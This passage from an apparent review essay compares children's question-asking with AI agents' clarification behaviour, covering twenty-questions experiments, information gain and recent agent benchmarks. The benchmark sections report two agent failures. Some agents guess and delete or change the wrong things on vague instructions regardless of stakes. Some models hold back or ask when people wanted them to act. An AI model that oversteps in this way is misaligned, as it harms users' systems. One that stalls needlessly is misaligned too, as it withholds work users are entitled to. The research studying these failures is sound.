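In most of these experiments, the child's uncertainty or ability varied. Neither Goupil and colleagues nor Vredenburgh and Kushnir changed how serious a mistake would be, so their results can't show whether young children ask more when mistakes are more serious. The children also needed help remembering or building, not working out what somebody meant. Beck and colleagues' envelope game is closer to an ambiguous instruction, and many five- and six-year-olds did badly at it.

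### Agents that guess whatever the stakes

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, did vary how serious a mistake would be. They took 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and worded each one in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one, where mistakes would spread and be hard to undo. The agents worked without anyone confirming their actions.

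When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they needed to in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and the software running it. Vague targets caused the most harm. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. In the folder example, increasing the time lost to a mistake from 10 minutes to 60 is enough to change the decision from guessing to asking. The test changed only a few words to signal the danger. It also used models well behind the current best, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer agents may be more careful.

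Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. A dangerous action with a clear target doesn't prompt a question in the same way, although the agent could still ask "Are you sure?"

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first harness offers asking as an explicit option. If they are right, the model resembles the infants who asked selectively only after an adult had shown them how.

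In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of missing information affect AI agents. They took 48 tasks and removed or made vague either the goal, the context an agent needed to reach it, or the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Five models, each in four harnesses, did every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear limits lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance with those limits by 73.0 points.

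The 73-point drop makes the agents look worse than they were. In half of the runs with unclear limits, the instructions left out the relevant limits, but Huang and colleagues still scored the agents against them. Compliance in those runs was unsurprisingly low, at 4.7%. The other half is a fairer test because the instructions included the limits but left them open to interpretation. Compliance in those runs was 46.6%, compared with 98.7% when the instructions were complete.

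Agents rarely asked about unclear limits. Nobody answered their questions during the test, but Huang and colleagues estimated that getting complete information from each question would have raised success by 15.3 points on tasks with unclear goals and by about 3 on tasks with unclear limits. An agent can usually finish the job without knowing the limits, but it often gets stuck if it doesn't know the goal. Markman and the Robinsons suspected that young children, similarly, notice a faulty message only when they can't act on it.

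### Agents that search when they should ask

Searching first was the best plan in the folder example only if the agent did the right thing when the search failed. Tao, Deng and colleagues tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) with a benchmark called DiscoBench, which has 211 multi-step research questions, mostly in Chinese. The researchers made some steps ambiguous, for instance by replacing a detail that identified one film with a description that fitted several. An agent could search the web, ask a simulated user or answer.

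They compared three ways of handling the same 146 ambiguous steps, averaged over nine models:

| What the agent did | Steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little or no searching | 56.5% |
| Searched heavily, then guessed | 51.9% |

Asking did so well partly because of how Tao and colleagues built the test. They gave the simulated user a clue that would resolve each ambiguity, but real users are less reliable. Also, a search could reveal many of these ambiguities but not settle them. If five films fit the description, reading more about all five won't show which one the user had in mind.

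Extra searching didn't make up for not asking. This doesn't mean that searching makes guesses worse, because the agents chose when to search and may have searched longer on harder steps. The gap between the two kinds of guessing is also small, and it was reversed for one of the nine models. Tao and colleagues think that repeated searches are often a sign that the model has already found several candidates. If so, the model has detected the ambiguity and failed to act on it.

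A model that rarely asks questions can still ask good ones. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were good.

### Would a rule fix it?

One remedy is to tell agents when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on cases where a written policy determined whether to act or ask, and they were between 97.3% and 100% accurate. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The same models also chose correctly at all 17 decision points in a simulated shop where they could use tools.

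Without a written policy, the results were much worse. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may call for permission. Depending on the model, its choices matched the majority view of three computer-science students between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. A model that always asked for permission would have matched it 47.7% of the time.

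The models did respond to danger when they judged a proposed action. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to take it by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because some of the paired scenarios differed in other ways too. Even so, the models responded much more than Ji and colleagues' agents, which hardly reacted to the possible damage.

Part of the explanation may be that judging an action is different from carrying out a task. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which the model had to use tools and could stop to ask a question. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool-using version left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, and either change could have caused the drop.

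So AI systems seem to have more trouble judging when a rule applies than following it. An agent told to "get approval before you permanently delete a file" can check whether it is about to do that, but one told to "ask if the request is unclear" still has to judge whether the request is unclear. General reminders help somewhat. When Tao and colleagues warned ten models about possible ambiguity, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. But a similar instruction from Dutta and colleagues also made GPT-5.4 repeat its questions.

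Narrow rules are worth writing to prevent the worst mistakes, such as deleting backups. But nobody can write a rule for every folder, and people disagree about what the rules should be. Pochampally's three students all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

### The case for asking less

People often delegate work so that they can stop thinking about it. A question interrupts whatever they are doing instead, and an agent that asks about every detail may take more of their attention than the task would have. When Pochampally's students thought a model should go ahead, the models still stopped 19% to 29% of the time. Even when the user hadn't requested an action, 53% of the students' votes were for taking it, whereas the models almost always held back.

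Figures from deployed agents are scarce, but Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding a mode with fewer interruptions, because people tire of approving requests. The figure doesn't show how often Claude asks for clarification, since these requests are for permission to act.

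The prompts can be worth showing even when people approve 93% of them. If reading one takes 10 seconds and 7% of them stop a mistake, they save time overall as long as the average mistake would take more than about two and a half minutes to fix. The bigger worry is that people who approve nearly everything may stop reading, and then the prompts take up time without preventing many mistakes.

Asking questions can also hurt an agent's performance when nobody is there to answer. In Huang and colleagues' test, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with about 10% in the other three harnesses. They got no replies, and their success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of agents in the Codex harness. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have put the NullClaw agents 6.4 points ahead.

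The same thing can happen to an agent that works overnight. If the user is asleep for the next eight hours, waiting for an answer about the reports folder would take far longer than the 18 minutes that a guess would waste on average. The agent can sort a copy of the folder and leave the originals where they are, so the spreadsheet links keep working and a wrong guess is easy to undo. It can then put its question at the top of the message the user will read in the morning.

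## How children choose informative questions

An AI agent that can ask its user only one question needs to choose a good one. Psychologists have studied how children choose questions mainly through the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In experiments, the child usually sees a fixed set of pictures or words and has to find the target in as few questions as possible. The experimenter knows every possible answer and can therefore calculate how informative each question was, although few conversations at home look like this.

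### From "Is it the dog?" to "Does it have four legs?"

The psychologists F. A. Mosher and J. R. Hornsby pioneered the experimental version of Twenty Questions in 1966 and sorted children's questions into two types. A hypothesis-scanning question, such as "Is it the dog?", tests one possibility. A constraint-seeking question, such as "Does it have four legs?", tests a group of them at once.

*Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) also describes a version without pictures, tried on children aged 6 to 11. A man's car has gone off the road and hit a tree, and the child has to find out why. The younger children tended to guess a complete story, for instance that the driver had swerved to avoid an animal. Older children more often asked broad questions, such as whether the weather had something to do with it, which got them closer to the answer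 (the car had skidded on a wet bend). About half of the older children could more or less explain that broad questions are useful. One wanted "to eliminate big things quickly" and then divide up what was left.

Later experiments found the same shift. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Herwig's 1982 experiment, hypothesis-scanning questions made up about 95% of preschoolers' questions, 90% of first graders' and 83% of second graders'. (Ruggeri's 2017 paper with Sim and Xu gives the preschoolers' figure as 100%.) In other studies, 80% of fifth graders' questions were constraint-seeking.

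### Measuring a question in bits

Expected information gain makes it possible to compare any two questions, whatever their type. The calculation starts with entropy, a measure of how uncertain somebody is. With *p*(*h*) for the probability of each possibility *h*:

*H* = −(the sum of *p*(*h*) × log₂ *p*(*h*) over all possibilities)

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. Eight have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. The expected gain from a yes-or-no question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

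Gain = *H*(before) − [*p*(yes) × *H*(after yes) + *p*(no) × *H*(after no)]

When a player must identify one of eight equally likely animals by asking yes-or-no questions, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. A question that splits the animals four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. Naming one animal ends the game one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven animals, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty left is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is only 0.54 bits. A player who keeps halving the set always finishes in three questions, while one who names the animals in turn needs 4.4 on average.

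Now suppose one of the eight has a probability of one half and the other seven share the rest equally. Asking whether it is the answer gains one bit of information, and half the time it also ends the game.

| Question | Gain if all eight are equally likely | Gain if one has a probability of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Name one animal (the favourite, if there is one) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Ask about a group of four (including the favourite, if there is one) | 1 | 0.86 |

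So the "childish" question, which guesses the most likely answer, can be the best one to ask. Starting with that guess and then halving the remaining options takes 2.4 questions on average, while halving the list every time still takes three.

There is a shortcut when each possibility would produce a definite yes or no. The gain then depends only on *p*, the chance of a yes:

Gain = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

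The expected information from a yes-or-no question is highest, at 1 bit, when *p*, the probability of a "yes", is one half, and it falls towards zero as the answer becomes more predictable. In the folder example, after the complaint about disk space, the agent put the chance that the user wanted the reports deleted at 55%. "Do you want them deleted?" tests only that interpretation and yields an expected 0.99 bits. "Should they stay in that folder?" covers both sorting and renaming, but yields only 0.44 bits because their combined probability is 9%.

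### Seven-year-olds adjust to the odds

Most twenty-questions experiments make every answer equally likely, which puts a child who guesses specific answers at a disadvantage. Ruggeri and Lombrozo varied these probabilities in a study of 174 people in Livorno, Italy: 58 children aged about 7, 46 aged about 10, and 70 young adults aged about 17. Ten cards gave possible reasons why a man was late for work. For about half the participants, all ten reasons were equally likely. For the others, two reasons each accounted for 10 of every 40 late arrivals, four accounted for 4 each, and four accounted for 1 each.

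When all the reasons are equally likely, asking about a single reason gains 0.47 bits on average. (The paper gives 0.15, which is the gain when the answer is no.) When the odds are unequal, asking about one of the two common reasons gains 0.81 bits. "Did he forget something?" is a better first question, gaining a full bit, because both common reasons involved forgetting something. But a child who asks about one common reason gives up much less information than a child who asks about a single reason when the odds are equal.

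These are the percentages of questions that were constraint-seeking:

| Age | Equal odds | Unequal odds |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 32 | 15 |
| About 10 | 27 | 12 |
| About 17 | 59 | 44 |

All three groups asked fewer constraint-seeking questions when the odds were unequal, and the drop was similar in each. For the seven-year-olds alone, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = .079). The evidence that they adapted comes mainly from the whole sample, where the effect was clear and showed no sign of depending on age.

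Children were worse at deciding which reason to name. When the odds were unequal and their first question named a reason, they chose one of the two most likely reasons less than half the time, while the young adults did so 88% of the time. Ruggeri and Lombrozo suspect that children relied on their own experience rather than the numbers on the cards, which they may not have fully understood.

The young adults asked about groups more often than the children did, but they didn't finish in significantly fewer questions. One explanation is that a lucky guess can end the game early. Another is that half of the young adults' hypothesis-scanning questions only looked like constraint-seeking ones. "Was it something to do with the bus?" sounds broad, but if only one of the possible reasons involves a bus, the question gains exactly as much information as naming that reason.

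A second experiment, with 273 new participants of similar ages, was closer to a real inquiry because it used no cards. A man, a boy or an alien had arrived late, and players had to work out the chain of causes, such as a driver running a red light and causing an accident, which led to a traffic jam. This task was much harder, and 70 of the 96 youngest children gave up. Among players who finished, 5% of questions were constraint-seeking at age 7, 16% at age 10 and 30% at age 17. These figures are far below the 80% that other studies found among fifth graders, so it is hard to predict how children will ask questions from their age without also knowing the task.

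The answers also affected what players asked next. After a "no" to a constraint-seeking question, 57% of their next questions were constraint-seeking, compared with 23% after a "yes". After a hypothesis-scanning question, the figures were 20% after a "no" and 6% after a "yes". This makes sense because a "no" often rules out the most likely explanation and leaves many unlikely ones with similar odds. However, the first comparison leaves out 73% of the youngest children, who hadn't asked enough constraint-seeking questions to be included. Ruggeri and Lombrozo had also expected players to ask broad questions more often about the alien, since nobody knows what makes aliens late, but they found no difference. Children and adults apparently assumed that aliens are late for the same reasons as people.

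Experience can help children choose well, too. In a 2014 experiment by Jonathan Nelson and colleagues, which Ruggeri and Lombrozo also describe, 8- to 10-year-olds chose questions from a list to identify a person or a number from a set of equally likely possibilities. The children were reasonably good at picking questions that divided the set evenly, and did best when the set resembled the world they knew. For example, if half the people were men and half were women, they tended to ask about gender first. Playing the number game first also improved their choices in the person game.

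### Recognising a good question before inventing one

Nelson's list spared the children the work of thinking up questions. Ruggeri and colleagues used the same approach with younger children in their 2017 experiments. A picture book told five-year-olds about Toma, a monster who was often late for school, and showed the reason for each day. Toma was then late again. One friend asked about a group of reasons ("Were you late because you could not find something?"), another named a single reason, and the child had to say which friend would find out first. There were four versions, and the gains below follow from the formula:

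| Toma's past reasons | Gain from asking about the group | Gain from naming one reason | Children who picked the better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasons, one day each | 1.00 (3 of 6 days) | 0.65 (1 of 6) | 70% |
| One reason on 5 of 8 days | 0.81 (2 of 8) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 73% |
| One reason on 5 of 8 days, also part of the group | 0.81 (6 of 8) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 70% |
| One reason on 3 of 10 days | 0.97 (4 of 10) | 0.88 (3 of 10) | 72% |

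Sixty children took part in the first two versions, 54 in the third and 54 in the fourth. The last two versions were meant to rule out simpler explanations. In the first two, a child could have succeeded by picking the question more likely to get a yes. In the third, that strategy would have led children to the group question, which most of them rejected. In the fourth, children who always chose the most frequent reason would have failed.

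These results are weaker evidence that any individual child understood the problem than they seem. Each child made one choice between two questions, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. If 40% of the children understood the problem and the rest guessed, 70% would pick the better question. The display also helped the children choose, because thought bubbles showed exactly which reasons each question covered.

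In another experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues asked 100 children aged three to five to choose between two questions. If they picked the better one, Toma answered "no" and they chose again, with a shorter list of reasons. The older half, who averaged nearly six, picked the better first question 66% of the time. The younger half, who averaged just over four, did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Of the children who got the first choice right, 69% also got the second right, even in versions where the better type of question had changed.

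Most children therefore seem to recognise a better question at five, about two years before they can reliably produce good ones. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* reports that adults also find it easier to recognise an informative question than to invent one, which suggests that the hard part is thinking of possible questions. The paper lists Jirout and Klahr's study as an exception.

The size of the gap also depends on the rules of the game. In a 2013 experiment by Legare and colleagues, children as young as four asked mostly effective constraint-seeking questions. But they could name a specific card only once, as their final answer, so they couldn't guess cards one by one, as children are usually tempted to do.

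### What holds young children back

To ask "Does it have four legs?", a child has to notice that several of the animals share this feature, put the question into words, and remember which animals are still possible. Researchers have proposed each of these as the obstacle to asking such questions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

**Finding a feature that groups the options.** In *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, Ruggeri and Feufel (2015) had 53 seven-year-olds, 61 ten-year-olds and 94 adults in Italy find one of 20 animals or professions by asking questions. Only the labels on the cards varied. Some participants saw general labels such as "dog" and "musician", and others saw specific ones such as "Dalmatian" and "flute player". Participants who saw general labels asked more effective questions, though they didn't need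 significantly fewer questions to finish.

Two follow-up studies looked for the reason. The general labels seemed to help people think of features that several items share, but didn't help them select the best feature from a list. Somebody who reads "Dalmatian" may think of spots, which don't help identify a group that includes sheep. Legare's experiment is consistent with this. Children aged four to six who could sort objects flexibly, by colour and then by pattern, also asked more effective questions. In a 2021 experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues with 125 children of that age, listing the features beforehand improved the questions.

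**Putting the question into words.** Listing the features for children also gives them the vocabulary, so it can't separate the problem of working out what to ask from the problem of putting it into words. Swaboda, Meder and Ruggeri (2022) tried to separate the two in *Finding the (Most Efficient) Way Out of a Maze*. In Berlin, 124 children aged four to seven played twenty questions with eight monsters. In one set, half the monsters were square and half were round, each pattern appeared on two monsters, and every monster had its own colour. Asking first about a shape would gain 1 bit of information, about a pattern 0.81 bits, and about a colour 0.54 bits. The same children also searched a maze with the same structure by lifting cards off its passages, which required no talking.

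Children searched more efficiently in the maze than in the monster game, but the difference shrank with age and had disappeared by seven. The maze could have helped because it made the structure visible rather than because it removed the need to talk, so the researchers ran the monster game again with another 135 children and cards showing the shapes, patterns and colours. When children could point at a card instead of asking a question, they did as well with the monsters as in the maze. More than half of the four-year-olds pointed every time, compared with 10% of the seven-year-olds. When children could see the cards but had to ask aloud, their questions were no better than in the first experiment. Practice in naming each monster's features didn't help either.

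This is good evidence that wording is a serious obstacle. However, before each turn in the pointing game, the experimenter asked whether the child wanted to know about shape, pattern or colour, which may also have helped by prompting the child to think in groups.

Young children get around the problem by borrowing questions. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* cites an analysis of 333 questions from two children between the ages of two and three. About 90% needed only small changes to something the child had already said or heard. In the paper's own experiments, five- to ten-year-olds and adults also reused other people's questions, more often when the question would be informative in the new situation. The children sometimes borrowed more than the adults did.

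Young children can be inefficient even when they don't need to use words. In *Preschoolers' information search strategies* (2023), 67 children aged four to six had to work out which kind of animal or plant lived on a planet by pointing at pictures one at a time. They took an average of 10.75 turns, compared with 7.44 for a computer that chose pictures at random, partly because the children kept going after only one answer was left. Excluding turns that could not have told them anything new, the children averaged 4.03, close to the 4.44 of a computer that always made the best choice.

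The paper concludes that the inefficiency comes mainly from unnecessary turns rather than immature language. The second comparison is lenient, though, because removing useless turns from the random computer's record lowers its average to 4.61, which makes even random choices look nearly perfect. The children also had no way to ask about a whole group, which is the part of twenty questions that young children find hardest.

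**Remembering.** The evidence that working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, matters is the weakest. Ruggeri and Lombrozo suggest that its growth may help children ask better questions, but they didn't measure it, and they note that very few studies of children's questions have. In a 2017 study by Kachergis and colleagues, 8- to 10-year-olds often misjudged which possibilities an answer had eliminated, which could be due to difficulty with memory or with reasoning.

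Forgetting earlier answers can't be the main reason young children ask narrow questions, because they do so from the first turn, before there are any answers to forget. In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's first experiment, only 28% of seven-year-olds opened with a constraint-seeking question, even though all ten cards were in front of them. Ruggeri and Feufel also kept every earlier question on the screen and darkened the eliminated items. Comparing several ways of grouping the cards could still overload a child's memory, but none of these experiments tested that.

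### Rules of thumb that imitate the formula

A five-year-old who picks the better question for Toma's friend is surely not calculating logarithms. The child could use the split-half heuristic, which is to choose the question whose chance of a yes is closest to one half. In a game with definite yes-or-no answers, this always leads to the same question as the formula, because the gain depends only on that chance. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show from children's choices which of the two methods they use. Children could even apply the heuristic by looking at the pictures and picking the thought bubble that covered closest to half of the days.

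Ruggeri and Lombrozo propose an even simpler rule: a child asks about a single possibility if it is sufficiently more likely than the others, and otherwise asks about a group. A child can follow this rule without a complete list of possibilities or exact probabilities. The rule also fits what most children did in all four versions of Toma's story. They preferred the question that named a single reason when that reason explained 5 of 8 days, and the question about a group when no reason stood out as much.

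If children calculated the gain itself, they should have succeeded more often when one question was much better than the other. Ruggeri and colleagues found no such pattern, which is mild evidence that children don't calculate it, though they say their samples may have been too small to show the pattern.

Expected information gain is still a good measure of children's questions, because a choice is just as good if a rule of thumb produced it. The difference between calculating the gain and using a rule matters when the rule doesn't suit the question. For example, a rule that compares the chance of a yes with one half can't be applied to "How old is 'old'?", which has many possible answers, but expected information gain can still be calculated by averaging over all of them. Ruggeri and Lombrozo's rule also depends on how large a lead counts as "sufficiently more likely", and on whether the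 child can think of a useful group to ask about. A child who can't will do better to name a single possibility.

### The best next question and the shortest game

The formula is also limited because it accounts for only the next question. *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) shows that neither information gain nor the split-half heuristic guarantees the shortest sequence of questions.

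A small invented example shows how this can happen. Eight guests are equally likely to be the target, and the player may ask only about glasses, hats, beards, scarves and badges:

| Guest | Features |
|---|---|
| Ada | Glasses, hat, scarf |
| Ben | Glasses, hat, badge |
| Cleo | Glasses, hat |
| Dan | Glasses, beard |
| Eli | Beard |
| Fay | Scarf |
| Gus | Badge |
| Hal | None |

Four of the eight guests wear glasses, so asking about glasses gains 1 bit. Three wear hats, so asking about hats gains only 0.95 bits. But after asking about glasses, the player has four guests left, and the best remaining question separates one from the other three. The game then takes an average of 3.25 questions. A player who starts with hats and hears "no" has five guests left, and asking about beards divides them into two and three. Starting with hats takes an average of 3.125 questions.

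The difference is one question in every eight games, which few players would notice. To find the better opening, a player has to compare every question that could follow each answer, and the number of combinations grows quickly as guests and features are added.

*Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (Meder, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people plan ahead when a game rewards it. In the study, 52 children aged about 8, 99 aged about 10 and 101 adults played a game in which they could identify the best first question only by planning. Both children and adults mostly chose the question that looked best for the next step, and the children searched as efficiently as the adults.

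## How AI systems choose what to ask

In the experiments with children, the pictures or cards on the table usually showed every possible answer. An AI agent has to write its own list of what the user might mean before it can work out which question would narrow that list fastest. Most systems researchers have built for this follow the same steps, and each step can go wrong.

### Generating and scoring questions

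1. The model lists possible interpretations and gives each a probability. The right one may be missing.
2. It drafts several questions. If all of them are poor, so is the best of them.
3. It predicts how the user would answer each question under each interpretation. Real users may answer differently, or not know the answer.
4. It scores each question by expected information gain. Errors from steps 1 and 3 carry over into the score.
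5. It asks the question with the highest score, which may not be the most useful one.
6. It uses the answer to update the list. Models often keep considering interpretations that an earlier answer has ruled out.

Leaving out an interpretation is the most harmful mistake, because no later step is designed to put it back. Under Bayes' rule, an interpretation that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the user says. Suppose the agent with the reports folder starts with 0.3 on deleting, 0.3 on archiving, 0.2 on sorting and 0.2 on renaming, but the user wants the reports merged into one document. If the user says no to deleting, archiving and sorting, the agent becomes certain that they want the files renamed. If it had reserved 5% for "something else", those three answers would have raised that to 21%, which is a good reason to ask an open question. Semantic collapse is the extreme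 case, in which the list has only one item and the agent gains 0 bits from any question.

Step 3 matters because an interpretation doesn't always settle the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of a model that is trying to guess a celebrity and knows only that he is a man born in the 20th century. It can't predict the answer to "Is this person European?" or to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" But if it knew that the celebrity was Steve Irwin, it could answer the first question and would still be guessing at the second. The full formula subtracts this leftover doubt:

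Gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the interpretation is known

With their illustrative numbers, the question about Europe gains 0.80 bits (0.97 − 0.17), and the question about metal gains 0.01 bits (0.89 − 0.88). An agent that looked only for unpredictable answers might ask the owner of the reports folder whether they had slept well, even though the answer wouldn't help it with the task.

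### How much the procedure helps

In *ChatGPT's information seeking strategy* (2023), Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues had ChatGPT play twenty questions. Choudhury and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models can write a sensible question in isolation but struggle to adapt to earlier answers. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the model received the full list of candidates at the start, so it did not have to come up with candidates itself.

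Results from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, show how much such a list is worth. Their method imagines the next few questions and answers as a branching tree, and picks the question that leads to the highest expected total score. They tested it on twenty questions, simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, with and without a list of the possible answers. These are GPT-4's success rates, in percent:

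| Task | No list, unaided | No list, with the method | List, unaided | List, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions, 111 common items | 48.6 | 55.3 | 50.5 | 71.2 |
| Twenty questions, 1,854 things | 16.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2 | 49.1 | 91.3 | 97.0 |
| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 45.7 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 88.0 |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 38.4 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 67.3 |

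Hu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 38.1% across five models. For GPT-4 with the list, average success over the five tasks rose from 57.7% to 72.2%, or 14.5 percentage points.

The list of options alone helped GPT-4 more than the method alone, which averaged 48.7%. But most of that gap comes from the task with five diseases, where knowing the options nearly reveals the answer. On the other four tasks, the list and the method helped about equally.

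BED-LLM gets no list and plans only one question ahead, but it raised success at twenty questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over the unaided model. Choudhury and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. Here are GPT-4o's success rates on 100 targets of each kind, in percent:

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 45 | 45 | 34 |
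| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Ignores whether the interpretation settles the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Model picks its favourite of the drafted questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Takes the list straight from the model, unchecked | 25 | 52 | 19 |

The last row shows the results when step 6 fails. GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more as the game went on. The full method checks every candidate against all the answers so far and drops those that don't fit, because calculating the information gain precisely doesn't help if the list of candidates is wrong. Without that check, the model did worse on animals and things than with no method at all.

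Five-year-olds can recognise good questions before they can invent them. The fourth row shows the reverse for GPT-4o, whose drafts included better questions than the ones it chose. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) found the same in a small test with 15 animals, where choosing among five drafts by estimated information gain clearly beat letting the model choose.

Models can also fail to pick the right question from options written for them. In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), each problem lacks one fact, and the model must choose which fact to ask for. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" Leading models of the time scored over 80% on school maths but only 40% to 50% on logic and planning puzzles. The maths problems were easier partly because they offered an average of 3.5 options, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning.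 But models also chose wrongly on puzzles they could solve when nothing was missing, and on the planning puzzles they tended not to answer "not sure" even though that was allowed. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do much better.

### Battleship against people

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people play a version of Battleship. A Captain hunts for ships on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a Spotter, who can see the whole board. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and models then played as Captain on the same boards.

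The researchers gave some of the models three aids, all based on a sample of boards that fitted the answers so far. The first picked the most informative of several questions the model had drafted. The second picked the square most likely to contain a ship. The third decided whether to ask or fire, by comparing the chance of a hit now with the chance after one more question.

With all three aids, Llama-4-Scout, a small model, outperformed people in 82% of games, up from 8%. It outperformed GPT-5 in 67%, up from 0%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The first of these aids added up to 0.227 bits of information per question. That is a large gain, because the researchers assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, which limits any yes-or-no question to 0.53 bits instead of 1. With this aid, the share of Llama-4-Scout's questions that it could already have answered itself fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

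With better questions alone, the weaker models got more information but didn't use it when they fired, and their play hardly improved. Their scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hits and penalises wasted shots. Llama-4-Scout scored 0.37 unaided and 0.76 with all three aids.

GPT-5 gained little from help with questions or shots, possibly because it already does something similar on its own. If so, today's stronger models probably need this help even less. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions a game and saved some for later in the game, while the weaker models used almost all of their 15 questions, mostly at the start.

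Battleship makes step 1 unusually easy because the rules define every legal board. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this, and that in less clearly defined settings a system might have to learn what the possibilities are. A user's request about a folder is one such setting, because no set of rules lists everything the user might want done with it.

### Weighing information by stakes

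The agent described earlier gives deleting and archiving a probability of 0.3 each, and sorting and renaming 0.2 each. If it can ask only one question and follows the procedure, it will ask "Should files leave the folder?", which has a 60% chance of a yes and gains 0.97 bits. "Should I delete them?" has a 30% chance of a yes and gains 0.88 bits.

Now suppose wrongly deleting the reports would take ten hours of rewriting to fix, and any other mistake would take ten minutes. The table compares the two questions for an agent that acts on the most likely reading, tossing a coin if two are tied, and for a careful agent that takes the action that would lose the least time on average.

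| | No question | "Should files leave the folder?" | "Should I delete them?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Chance of a wrong deletion, likeliest reading | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| Expected cost, likeliest reading | 214 minutes | 94 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Expected cost, careful agent | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

If the user says that files should leave the folder, deleting and archiving are still equally likely. The more informative question therefore leaves open the one choice where a mistake can't be undone, since the agent might delete files that the user wanted to archive. Only the second question guards against this mistake. The careful agent archives when in doubt, so it avoids the mistake with either question, but it still does slightly better with the second.

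Information gain would be the right measure if the agent could keep asking until it was certain. It would need two questions if it started with the first, and an average of 2.1 if it started with the second. If it can ask only one question, it should choose the one that most improves what it does next, which means ranking questions by the value of asking.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to ask a question or act. A model estimates how likely each interpretation is, predicts the possible answers to each question and re-estimates those likelihoods for each answer. The system then asks the most valuable question, or acts if no question is valuable enough to justify asking. The tests covered guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and online shopping. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal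 guess, so the same amount of doubt could justify more questions in diagnosis.

The system matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 points when the penalty for asking was high. One alternative kept asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had to tune by hand for each task and each penalty. But Dong and colleagues also set the value of each outcome. An agent in real use has to judge for itself how bad a mistake would be, and the agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely reacted to the possible damage.

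### Training a model to skip the list

Listing interpretations and scoring questions takes many model calls for every question asked. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to produce informative questions directly. The small model can ask a simulated user a question after each action another agent takes in customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline.

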